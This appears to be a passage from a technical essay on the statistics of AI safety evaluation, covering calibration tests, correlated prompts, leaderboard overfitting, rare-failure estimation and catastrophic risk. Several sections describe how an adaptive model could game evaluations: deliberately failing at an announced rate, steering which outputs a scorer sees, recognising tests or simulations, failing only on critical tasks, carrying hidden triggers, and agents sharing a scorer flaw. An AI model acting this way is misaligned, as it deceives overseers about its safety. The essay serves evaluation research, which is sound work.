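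A million random tests without a failure still show that the average failure rate is below about 3 in a million, which holds here, since the true rate is 1 in 4 million. The impossibility result is about the number of failing inputs, which the average failure rate does not determine.

Tests can support a claim about every input if the model's structure links its behaviour on tested inputs to its behaviour on untested ones. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which check whether the number of ones among certain chosen bits is odd. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If the evaluator knows that the model computes some parity function, 20 random tests will expose a wrong one with more than 99.9999% probability.

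### When the model forecasts its own failures

Developers can also ask a model how likely its answer is to be wrong or unsafe, and compare these reports with what happens. The usual check is calibration: of the answers to which the model assigns a 10% risk, about 10% should be failures. Suppose the model makes forecast $d$ in $n(d)$ of $T$ rounds, and a share $\bar a(d)$ of those rounds end in failure. The calibration error is

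$$K_T = \sum_d \frac{n(d)}{T}\,\bigl|\bar a(d) - d\bigr| .$$

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who knows nothing about the events can bring this error close to zero, whatever happens. Hart recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022) that the two received many rejections on the grounds that the result "cannot be true", and that the paper took seven years to appear in a journal.

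Hart's own proof, from 1995, treats the problem as a game between a weather forecaster and an opponent who controls the rain. Suppose first that the forecaster knows the opponent's strategy, and so knows the probability of rain each day given the history. The forecaster announces that probability, rounded to the nearest of $N$ evenly spaced values. Rounding adds at most $1/(2N)$ to the calibration error.

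The rest of the error comes from chance. The difference between the outcome and its probability is a martingale difference, so the variance of its sum over the days with forecast $d$ is at most a quarter of the expected number of such days. Summing over all $N$ forecasts, the expected error from chance is at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{N/T}$. After $N^3$ days this is also at most $1/(2N)$, so the expected total error is at most $1/N$.

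The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every strategy the opponent can use. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that a single randomised strategy does as well against all of them. Without knowing anything about the weather, the forecaster can guarantee an expected error of at most 10 percentage points after 1,000 days and 1 point after a million.

Foster later derived the result for yes-or-no outcomes from Blackwell's approachability theorem, and *A Geometric Proof of Calibration* (Mannor and Stoltz, 2009) extended this to any finite number of outcomes. For yes-or-no outcomes, their payoff vector has one coordinate for each possible forecast. Each day, the coordinate for that day's forecast is the forecast minus the outcome, and the others are zero. Each coordinate of the average payoff is therefore the difference between a forecast and the observed frequency on the days it was made,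 weighted by how often it was made.

The target is the set of vectors whose coordinates have absolute values summing to at most $\epsilon$. Whatever the probability of rain, the forecaster can respond with a forecast within $\epsilon$ of it, which gives an expected payoff inside the target. This satisfies Blackwell's condition, so the target is approachable. A model can therefore control the average in a calibration test using the same theorem that an overseer uses to control a model's average.

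The forecaster has to randomise, because an opponent who could predict each forecast could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, making every forecast wrong by at least 50 points. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2018), in *Online Learning*, treat calibration and approachability as two cases of one framework. They prove that the error can shrink in proportion to $T^{-1/2}$ on a more lenient measure, which takes the largest discrepancy among similar forecasts instead of the total. For $K_T$ itself, Hart's bound on the error shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/3}$, and he cites a proof that no forecaster can guarantee an error below the order of $T^{-0.472}$.

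Calibrated reports can also be useless. *Predictions as statements and decisions* points out that a constant forecast of 50% can be well calibrated but poor. Suppose security tasks make up a tenth of a coding assistant's work, and it fails on 20% of them and on no other tasks. If it reports a 2% risk for every task, it is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone decide which code to check. A model that controls its own failures can achieve calibration even more easily, by announcing a 5% risk and then deliberately failing 5% of the time.

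### Tests that are harder to game

Evaluators could make the test stricter by checking calibration separately on selected rounds, for example only on days after rain. Ehud Lehrer showed in 2001 that a forecaster can pass such tests too. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) explains that Alvaro Sandroni's broader 2003 result covers every test whose verdict depends only on the forecasts and the outcomes. If an expert who announces the true probabilities is likely to pass such a test, a strategic forecaster who knows nothing is likely to pass it as well, whatever the outcomes.

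The reasoning is the same as in Hart's proof. If the test passes an honest expert with 95% probability in every possible world, then for each world there is a way of forecasting that passes with 95% probability. The minimax theorem then guarantees that one randomised strategy works in every world. Sandroni's theorem covers tests of a fixed length, and later work extended it to tests with no fixed end.

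One way to avoid the problem is to test a forecaster's whole theory, including the probabilities it gives for histories that never occur. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) constructed such a test in *A nonmanipulable test*. It accepts the true theory with probability one, and a forecaster who knows nothing has no strategy that is sure to do well. A person could not write down a complete theory, since even 100 yes-or-no rounds have about $10^{30}$ possible histories. But an evaluator can run copies of a frozen model on histories that did not happen and record what it would have reported.

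Restricting the possible worlds can also make a test impossible to game. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* gives such a test, using only forecasts and outcomes, for data whose order does not matter. This condition is a poor fit for a model that changes during the run. The guarantee is also modest, as it is for the test of whole theories. An ignorant forecaster can't ensure a good chance of passing in every possible world, but may still pass in many of them.

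Another approach is to compare forecasters. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (2019) cites two such proposals from 2008, by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein and by Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart. The earlier betting argument shows why comparison can help. Suppose one forecaster announces the true probabilities. A rival's score in each round is the probability the rival gave to the actual outcome, divided by the probability the informed forecaster gave. The product of these scores behaves like wealth in a fair game, so by Ville's inequality the rival has at most a 5% chance of ever being ahead by a factor of 20.

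A comparative test needs at least one informed forecaster, because comparing two ignorant ones can only identify the better guesser. Olszewski and Sandroni responded to proposals for such tests in *Manipulability of comparative tests* (2009). A forecaster can also win by exploiting a rival's forecasts. Suppose one forecaster says 80% on days when it rains 60% of the time. A rival who sees those forecasts and says 60% instead will have a lower average squared error, 0.24 against 0.28, without knowing anything else about the weather. Foster and Hart developed a general method for beating other forecasters this way in *Calibeating* (2022), so models under comparison should not see each other's reports.

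According to *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023), Olszewski and Sandroni proved in 2007 that no payment contract can attract every informed forecaster and deter uninformed ones when expertise means knowing which model of the world is correct.

Limits on computation provide some protection, but not where safety evaluators would most need it. The computation per round of Mannor and Stoltz's algorithm grows roughly as $\epsilon^{-(A+1)}$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance and $A$ is the number of possible outcomes. With a tolerance of 0.1, that is on the order of 1,000 steps for a yes-or-no forecast and 100 billion for a forecast over ten outcomes. A model that reports only whether it expects to fail can therefore game a calibration test with little computation. The higher figure applies only to this algorithm, and a faster one might exist.

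### Why an outside scorer is different

These results do not weaken a bound on a failure rate when an outside scorer grades the outputs. A calibration test compares reports with outcomes, and the forecaster passes by adjusting the reports. A failure rate doesn't use the model's reports, so the model can lower it only by producing outputs that the scorer marks as safe. If the scorer is accurate, a model trying to pass must behave safely throughout the test.

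The minimax argument fails at its first step for a test that requires a failure rate below 1%. That step needs a way to pass the test in every possible world. A forecast test provides one because it has to accept an honest expert even in a world where it rains every day. The failure-rate test rejects a model that fails half the time, however accurately the model predicts its failures.

The forecasting results matter again if the model's risk reports determine which outputs the scorer sees. Suppose the scorer checks only answers that the model rates as having at least a 5% risk of failure. A model that fails on 2% of its answers can report a 2% risk every time. Its reports are perfectly calibrated, but the scorer never sees a failure. The developer can use the reports to pick extra answers to check, but should still estimate the failure rate from a random audit.

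## Whether the tests are independent

Even with an accurate scorer, 1,000 scored answers can provide far less information than 1,000 independent tests would. A model that fails on one prompt tends to fail on others from the same template, and developers often revise a model after seeing its results and then test it again on the same prompts. Separate test runs can also affect one another.

### Prompts that share a template

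An evaluator who needs many prompts may write a few templates and vary the details, such as the name of a weapon or the language of the request. Suppose there are $n$ prompts, with $m$ from each template. Every score has variance $\sigma^2$, two scores from the same template have correlation $r$, and scores from different templates are independent. To find the variance of the average, add up all the variances and covariances and divide by $n^2$. Each score contributes its own variance and a covariance of $r\sigma^2$ with each of the $m-1$ others from its template, so

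$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\,r\bigr].$$

Statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. Dividing $n$ by it gives the number of independent prompts that would give the same precision. For 1,000 prompts from 50 templates with a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the prompts give the same precision as about 149 independent ones. If 5% of the 1,000 prompts fail, the usual 95% margin of error is 3.5 percentage points, compared with 1.4 if all the prompts were independent.

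Writing more prompts from the same 50 templates hardly helps, because however many there are, they give no more information than 50/0.3, or about 167, independent prompts.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises evaluators to print a standard error next to every average and to use a clustered standard error when questions come in groups. This adds the observed covariances within each group to the ordinary formula:

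$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s),$$

where $s_{i,c}$ is the score on question $i$ in group $c$. Miller applied it to Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM asks the same maths questions in several languages. The last column below divides the number of questions by the square of the ratio.

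| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 700 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides less evidence. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, implements clustered standard errors. It notes that the statistics are decades old, but evaluators lacked a standard tool for using them.

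Several answers to the same prompt also form a group. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Collecting more answers per question can then reduce the variance by at most two thirds, the same reduction as tripling the number of questions.

The precision of an average also depends on its composition. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined an equally weighted average of two benchmarks, one with 1,319 questions and the other with 14,042, for a family of fine-tuned models. The smaller benchmark accounted for 91% of the variance of the average. A safety score that gives every category of harm the same weight can likewise be imprecise because of one small category.

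If no prompt fails, the scores and their clustered standard error are all zero, so the evaluator cannot estimate $r$. A cautious evaluator can instead count each template as a single test that is passed only if none of its prompts fails. With 50 independently chosen templates and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then 5.8%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 independent prompts.

The martingale bound for dependent rounds still holds here, because it covers only the templates in the run. Suppose a model fails on every prompt from 1% of the templates the evaluator could have chosen, and on no others. A random sample of 50 templates has a $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%, chance of including none of these templates. If that happens, the chance of failure given the history is zero in all 1,000 rounds, so an upper bound of 0.3% on the conditional failure rate is correct. But the failure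 rate on a newly chosen template is 1%, and testing more prompts from the original 50 templates would never reveal it.

### Picking the best of several variants

Developers usually train several versions of a model before they release one. Suppose a developer has 27 versions, each with a true failure rate of 2%. The developer tests each version on its own random sample of 1,000 prompts and publishes only the lowest failure rate. On average, the published rate will be about 1.2%, although the chosen version is no safer than the others.

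If the developer discloses the number of variants, readers can divide the 5% error probability among them, as they would for several metrics. Hoeffding's margin at 1,000 tests then rises from 3.9 points to 5.6. This correction also works if the developer gives all the variants the same test, as long as it created the variants before seeing any results.

### Building a model from earlier scores

The correction fails if the developer uses the scores to design the next variant. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack that shows why. For example, a filter might have to label 4,000 requests, half of them harmful, as harmful or harmless. A developer who knows nothing about the requests submits filters that label them at random. Each filter is right about half the time, but some do slightly better by luck. The developer discards every filter that scored below 50% and builds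 a final filter that labels each request by a majority vote of the rest.

The surviving filters are right on only about 50.6% of the test requests on average, but the vote combines their small advantages. On new requests, each filter is still right half the time. The table gives approximate expected scores on the test.

| Random filters submitted | Score of the best single filter | Score of the majority vote |
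|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% |
| 10,000 | 53.0% | 81.4% |

With $k$ submissions and $n$ test items, the error from picking the best filter grows with $\sqrt{(\ln k)/n}$, while the error from the vote grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$ until the score nears its maximum. The developer never sees the correct labels and adapts only once, when choosing which filters to include in the vote.

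This problem is studied in a field called adaptive data analysis. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues ask how large a data set must be to answer $m$ questions accurately when each question may depend on earlier answers. If the analyst fixes all the questions in advance, the required size grows with $\ln m$. If the analyst adapts and receives exact averages, the required size grows in proportion to $m$, which is no better than collecting fresh data for every question. Adding random noise to each answer reduces this growth to roughly $\sqrt m$.

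Noise helps because it makes the answers differentially private, meaning that replacing any one item in the data hardly changes the probability of any answer. The analyst therefore learns about the population but very little about which items are in the test, and cannot tailor the next question to them. This method needs fewer items than collecting fresh data for every question only when there are many questions. For 100 questions and an accuracy of 5 points, the paper's formula (with its unknown constant set to 1) gives about 177,000 items, while fresh data for every question would require about 166,000.

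Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, prove that no efficient method can accurately answer on the order of $n^2$ adaptive questions from $n$ samples, if the data are complex enough and standard assumptions in cryptography hold. In the proof, an analyst uses the answers to work out which items are in the sample, then asks about a property for which the sample is unrepresentative. For a test with 1,000 items, the limit is on the order of a million questions. A developer is likely to submit far fewer versions than that, and most developers are much less hostile than the analyst in the proof.

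### Releasing less information

An evaluator can keep a test set reliable for more uses by limiting what developers learn from it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a reusable holdout. The analyst has full access to a training set but can query the holdout set (the hidden test data) only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each query, the algorithm compares the training-set average with the holdout average. If the two are close, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the holdout average is close to it. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout average with noise added.

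Each large difference uses up part of a fixed budget, and the algorithm stops answering when it runs out. Questions that show no overfitting use almost none of the budget, so the number of questions can be exponential in the size of the holdout.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on pure noise. They generated 10,000 random attributes and assigned labels by coin toss, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. They then kept the 500 attributes that seemed most predictive on the training set, provided that the holdout results agreed. The resulting classifier scored over 63% accuracy on the same holdout, while Thresholdout's estimates stayed close to the true accuracy. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes did predict the label, and the researchers still found a good classifier using Thresholdout. However, the settings in both experiments were looser than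 the proof requires.

Blum and Hardt's own solution, the Ladder, releases even less information. It reports a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, a margin of 0.05 allows at most about 20 new scores. Everything the developer learned can be reconstructed from a list of these scores and when they were reported. The number of possible lists is limited, which limits the number of models the developer could have submitted, so Hoeffding's inequality can be used to bound the error for all of them at once.

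The Ladder's error is at most of order $(\ln(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, and this bound grows very slowly with the number of submissions. But the guarantee is weak for a test of ordinary size. With 4,000 items and 1,000 submissions, it limits the error only to about 22 percentage points at 95% confidence, even with the best choice of margin. The Ladder does much better against the voting attack, because only about seven of 1,000 random filters would set a new record and the developer learns nothing about the others. In Blum and Hardt's simulation of the attack, the Ladder's error stayed within the range that chance alone would produce.

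The guarantee also assumes that each developer has one account and follows one score. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) derives a sample size for the Ladder that grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Allouah and Duchi (2026) report a similar problem with multiple metrics in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* If users can weight the metrics freely, a model that is unremarkable under one weighting can be the best under another, and each new best model reveals something about the test.

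For a fixed number of metrics and a fixed level of accuracy, the required test size still grows only with $\ln k$. But if the number of metrics is a large enough multiple of $\ln k$, the required size grows with $\sqrt k$, as it does when the evaluator has to answer arbitrary questions. A developer who tracks separate failure rates for many kinds of harm, plus helpfulness, therefore cannot rely on the protection that the Ladder gives a single score.

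### Evidence from real leaderboards

For years, reusing test data seemed to do little damage in practice. Allouah and Duchi summarise studies in which researchers collected new images for established vision benchmarks. Accuracy shifted, but the models that had done better on the old images mostly did better on the new ones. An analysis of more than 100 competitions on the machine-learning platform Kaggle also found little evidence of severe overfitting. Blum and Hardt had earlier found the same in 1,785 submissions to a single Kaggle contest. They attribute this to developers reacting only to clear improvements, which is in effect what the Ladder does.

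This evidence is less reassuring for a safety claim than for a ranking. If every model does somewhat worse on new data, the best one can still rank first, but a claim that its failure rate is below 2% may no longer be true.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives more troubling evidence from language models. The researchers studied Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. They found that it let some companies test many variants privately and publish only the best, and that Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. To measure the effect of luck, they submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

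Singh and colleagues also trained models on conversations from the site. Raising the share of this data in training from 0% to 70% increased the win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefits on other tasks. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The paper also gives inconsistent estimates of how much private testing raises scores in simulation (about 100 points for 10 variants in one place, about 50 points for 20 in another). The experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on that simulation.

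Related variants tend to make the same mistakes, which limits what a developer can gain by choosing among them. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 correlated variants would require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. On another leaderboard, they examined 394 claims that one model was better than the model ranked just below it. In 391 cases the difference was too small to support the claim, even without correcting for hidden variants, so ordinary sampling error was a bigger problem there than selection.

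Training directly on the test has a much larger effect. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), a small model trained on public test questions scored 92.0% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 80.9% for the best model on the official leaderboard.

Allouah and Duchi tested whether a developer could exploit scores alone. Their attack resembles the majority vote above, except that each random submission chooses between two existing language models for every prompt. They tried it on four benchmarks, in 250 trials each. The final system never came first on fresh data, but it came first on the test in 48.5% of trials on average when they saw only new records on a single overall score. This rose to 95.2% when they saw the separate task scores of every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on all tasks.

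These were deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has the same effect. But safety teams often read individual failures, retrain the model to remove them and follow many metrics, and the older evidence does not cover this practice. After such retraining, a low failure rate on the same prompts shows that the fix worked on those prompts, but it is little evidence about other prompts.

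### Test runs that influence each other

Tests can also become dependent while running. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had exchanged messages. If one such agent finds a flaw in the scorer, or recognises that it is in a test, it can tell the rest, and hundreds of scores may then reflect a single discovery.

Even a slight influence between runs can remove most of the evidence. If the scores of 1,200 runs have a pairwise correlation of only 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 1,199 × 0.01, or about 13, and the runs provide only as much evidence as about 92 independent ones.

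A clustered standard error cannot correct for this, because it estimates the correlation by comparing separate groups, and here every run belongs to the same group. The deviations from the average therefore cancel out, and the formula gives a value close to zero. An evaluator who applied it mechanically would conclude that the result was almost exact.

An evaluator could get independent results by dividing 1,200 agents into 60 groups of 20, with no files, network or memory shared between groups. Even if messages spread within a group, the evaluator still has at least 60 independent results. Resetting an agent between runs also prevents notes from one run from influencing the next. But frequent resets change what the test measures, because an agent that will keep notes for months after release may behave differently from one that loses them every hour. Each run should therefore last about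 as long as the agent will run after release.

### Fresh and private tests

The simplest protection against reuse is to test every version of a model on prompts that had no influence on its development, but this requires many more prompts. An evaluator with 10,000 prompts could test one version with a Hoeffding margin of 1.2 points, or ten successive versions on 1,000 prompts each with a margin of 3.9 points. The new prompts should also come from new templates, because variations on the old ones may resemble cases the developer has already fixed.

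A less demanding option is to keep the prompts secret and tell the developer only whether each version passed. Dwork and colleagues include a method of this kind in their paper on the reusable holdout. Suppose the developer submits up to 27 versions and stops at the first pass. Before each submission, the developer has learned from the test only that every earlier version failed. The developer could therefore have planned the whole sequence without seeing the test, so the correction for 27 fixed variants applies. With 1,000 prompts, the margin is 5.6 points however the developer chooses the next version.

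This works only if the developer learns nothing else, such as the exact score or which category failed. The prompts can also leak when a model runs on its developer's own servers. Singh and colleagues note that companies that serve their models to Chatbot Arena this way can collect every prompt users send them. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) objects that private benchmarks depend on a trusted third party and that outsiders cannot easily reproduce their results. It also warns that a developer who knows which subjects a test covers can train heavily on them without seeing any of the questions.

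Disclosure helps reduce selection bias. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish the score of every variant, including private ones, and limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three.

### Testing the training process

In a 2025 talk, *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, OpenAI safety researcher Adam Kalai proposes making the unit of testing much larger by evaluating the program that trains a model instead of the finished model. Researchers would run this program from the beginning in many simulated environments, each with its own synthetic training data and simulated people. For each environment, they would also write a program to check whether the outcome was a failure, such as the AI taking control or someone using it to cause a catastrophe.

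If the environments are independent draws from one distribution, the calculation for a clean run is the same as for single prompts. After 299 clean environments, researchers could claim with 95% confidence that the process fails in fewer than 1% of environments from that distribution. Within each environment, the model can remember earlier tests, retrain on its mistakes or exchange messages with copies of itself without affecting the calculation, because each environment counts as one result.

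The guarantee covers only further draws from the same distribution. For it to apply to the real world, researchers would have to design a distribution from which the real world is a plausible draw. Kalai argues that a wide range of simulations is safer than one detailed simulation, which gives no guarantee if it is wrong. But a model that could recognise every simulation might behave well in all of them and fail in the real world.

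The other sources of dependence can return at this larger scale. If 299 environments all run on the same five simulators, they may provide little more evidence than five tests. If developers redesign the training process after each failure and run it again in the same environments, they are reusing a test set. To avoid this, they need new environments for every version of the process, and each environment requires a complete training run. Kalai acknowledges that the proposal is expensive and would need more efficient methods to be practical.

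## Whether a bounded average prevents serious harm

Suppose the tests are independent, the scorer is accurate, and a developer can correctly claim that a model will fail in at most 0.1% of a million uses. This still allows 1,000 failures, and an adaptive model could fail where it does the most damage.

For example, 1,000 of the million uses might be critical tasks, such as changing the settings of a hospital's network, where a failure costs $100,000. In all other uses a failure costs $10. If the model fails 1,000 times, the failure rate is 0.1% wherever the failures occur. If they occur at random, about one hits a critical task and the total cost is about $110,000. If they occur on exactly the critical tasks, the total cost is $100 million.

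An average may be enough when every harm is small and reversible, as in the low-stakes settings that Christiano describes. If no failure in the example could cost more than $10, then 1,000 failures would cost at most $10,000, however they were distributed. But the developer would still have to show that no single failure can do serious damage, because a failure rate doesn't measure how severe each failure is.

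### Weighting failures by severity

An evaluator can instead include the damage in the score. Let $c_t$ be the loss in round $t$ and $M$ the largest possible loss. Then $c_t/M$ is a score between 0 and 1, so the Azuma–Hoeffding bound applies to it even if the model adapts. Multiplying by $M$ again gives, with 95% probability,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \mathbb{E}[c_t \mid H_{t-1}] < \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T c_t + M\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2T}} .$$

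The margin is now proportional to the worst possible loss. With $M$ = $100,000, it is $3,870 per use after 1,000 tests and $122 after a million. On average, the model that fails at random costs $0.11 per use, and the one that fails on every critical task costs $100. Because $100 is below the $122 margin, even a million tests without any loss would not rule out the second model with this formula.

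Testing critical tasks separately requires far fewer tests. If the model completes about 3,700 critical tasks and 370 ordinary tasks without failing, its failure rate is at most 0.1% on critical tasks and 1% on ordinary ones. Each of these bounds has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, which keeps the total error probability within 5%. Each group then adds at most about $0.10 to the average loss, so about 4,100 tests limit the average loss to $0.20 per use. This method requires the evaluator to know which tasks are critical and how common they are, and the model must not behave better on critical tasks when it is being tested.

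The calculation also requires an upper limit on the loss. If losses have a heavy tail, a few extreme cases can dominate the average. Suppose losses have no upper limit, and losses ten times as large are only 12.6 times as rare. Halving the typical error of the average then takes about 2,000 times as many tests, compared with four times as many for data with finite variance. If losses ten times as large are at most ten times as rare, the expected loss is infinite. If nothing is known about the tail, no number of tests can bound the expected loss, because a loss too rare to appear in the tests could be large enough to outweigh all the others.

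An evaluator can instead report how often severity exceeds each of several thresholds. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) defines risk this way. A developer could then accept a 1% chance of a loss above $10 but only a one-in-a-million chance of a loss above $100,000. This avoids trading many small harms against one large one, but the evaluator still has to measure very small probabilities.

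### How many tests a rare failure needs

To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million, an evaluator needs about 3 million independent tests without a failure, by the rule of three. If one test fails, the total rises to about 4.7 million. This may be affordable for short answers, since 3 million tests at one cent each cost $30,000. But 3 million tests of an agent that works for 12 hours at a time would take about 4,100 years of running time, which the developer would have to spread over thousands of copies.

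Even a harmful-output rate of one in a million may be too high for a widely used model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that at a million queries a day, this rate means about one harmful output a day. At a billion queries a day, it would mean about 1,000.

A clean record also says little about a much longer period of use. If an evaluator initially considers all failure rates between 0 and 1 equally plausible, the chance that the next $m$ uses are all clean after $n$ clean tests is

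$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

After a million clean tests, the chance that the next million uses are also clean is about 50%. For the next billion uses, it is about 0.1%. A different starting assumption would change these figures, but the evaluator would need evidence from outside the tests to justify it.

Life-critical software poses the same problem. In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability such software needs. They considered required failure probabilities of $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-9}$ for missions of one to ten hours. They also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures seen as programmers fix bugs, still require excessive testing.

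They reached the same conclusion about fault-tolerant software, which runs several separately written programs on the assumption that they fail independently. A developer who makes the same assumption about an AI model and its monitor could greatly underestimate how often both fail. Suppose the model fails once in 1,000 uses and the monitor normally misses one failure in 1,000. If they fail independently, both fail once in a million uses. But if this model's failures are unusually hard to detect and the monitor misses a tenth of them, both fail once in 10,000 uses. Checking the one-in-a-million figure directly takes the same 3 million tests as before.

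Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made the related argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the requirements for critical software are often near or beyond the limit of what anyone can achieve or demonstrate. They recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that their paper grew out of requirements for fewer than $10^{-9}$ failures per hour. Demonstrating such a rate by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

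### Extrapolating from smaller samples

Language models have an advantage over aircraft software here. They sample their text at random, so even when a model gives a harmless answer in a test, a developer can often calculate or estimate the probability that it would have given a harmful one.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to predict the worst query among many from a small sample. They call the probability that a query produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for large $n$

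$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

for some constants $C$ and $k$. The researchers estimate these constants from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the sample and extend the curve to larger $n$.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\ln Q(n)$ by 2/3. The formula predicts that the worst query will have an elicitation probability of about 0.2% among 10,000 queries, 1.7% among 100,000 and 6.5% among a million. An evaluator who only counted harmful answers to 1,000 queries would probably see none.

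Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes and models they tried for worst-query forecasts, 72% were that close, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a standard bell curve to all the queries underestimated it 72% of the time.

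A factor of ten is a large error for a safety claim. Most of these experiments also measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence rather than of any harmful answer. The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution and that attackers do not adapt. It would also fail if the model had a hidden trigger that always made it harmful but was otherwise harmless, because results from test queries without the trigger would have no upward trend to extrapolate.

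To apply this to all harmful answers, an evaluator needs to estimate each query's risk without much compute. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, sample answers from that version, and weight each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer with probability 1 in 10,000 and the unsafe version gives one half the time. In 500 answers, the original model has a 95% chance of giving no harmful ones, while the unsafe version gives about 250. In the simplest case, each harmful answer from the unsafe version gets a weight of 0.0002, and the estimate of the original model's rate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. In practice the weights vary, which makes the estimate less precise. Angell and colleagues found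 that the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Their experiments also show how much testing one answer per prompt can miss. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Rewording could matter even more. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the model's estimated risk of a harmful answer rose from about one in 8 million to 28% with the most harmful of 25 paraphrases.

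The method requires access to the model's weights, and it works well only if the unsafe version is likely to give the same harmful answers as the original. If the original also gives a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version almost never gives, a small sample will usually miss it and the estimate will be too low.

Eshra and colleagues' method needs only the model's outputs. It generates random prompts, keeps those with the most severe responses, varies them to produce prompts whose responses are at least as severe, and repeats. If each stage keeps the top 10%, and 40% of the prompts exceed the target severity after three stages, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.4, or 0.04%. The researchers obtained estimates for 12 models with as few as 200 evaluations. However, they measured only overlong and repetitive responses, and their prompts are token sequences generated from random numbers,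 so they do not present the results as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

### When one failure is too many

Some harms leave no opportunity to correct the model afterwards. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner for which any mistake might be irreparable. Let $\mu_t$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round $t$, given that none has happened before. The chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product

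$$\prod_{t=1}^T \mu_t .$$

A sum of losses is the wrong measure because it lets a good round make up for a bad one. In a product, good rounds cannot make up for a zero, because a single zero makes the whole result zero.

An average risk of catastrophe of 0.1% per round can still make catastrophe likely over many rounds. If the risk is the same in each of 1,000 rounds, the chance of surviving them all is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. Any other distribution of risk with the same average gives a lower chance. For example, catastrophe could be certain in one round and impossible in the other 999. To guarantee a 95% chance of survival from the average alone, the average risk over 1,000 rounds must be at most 0.005%.

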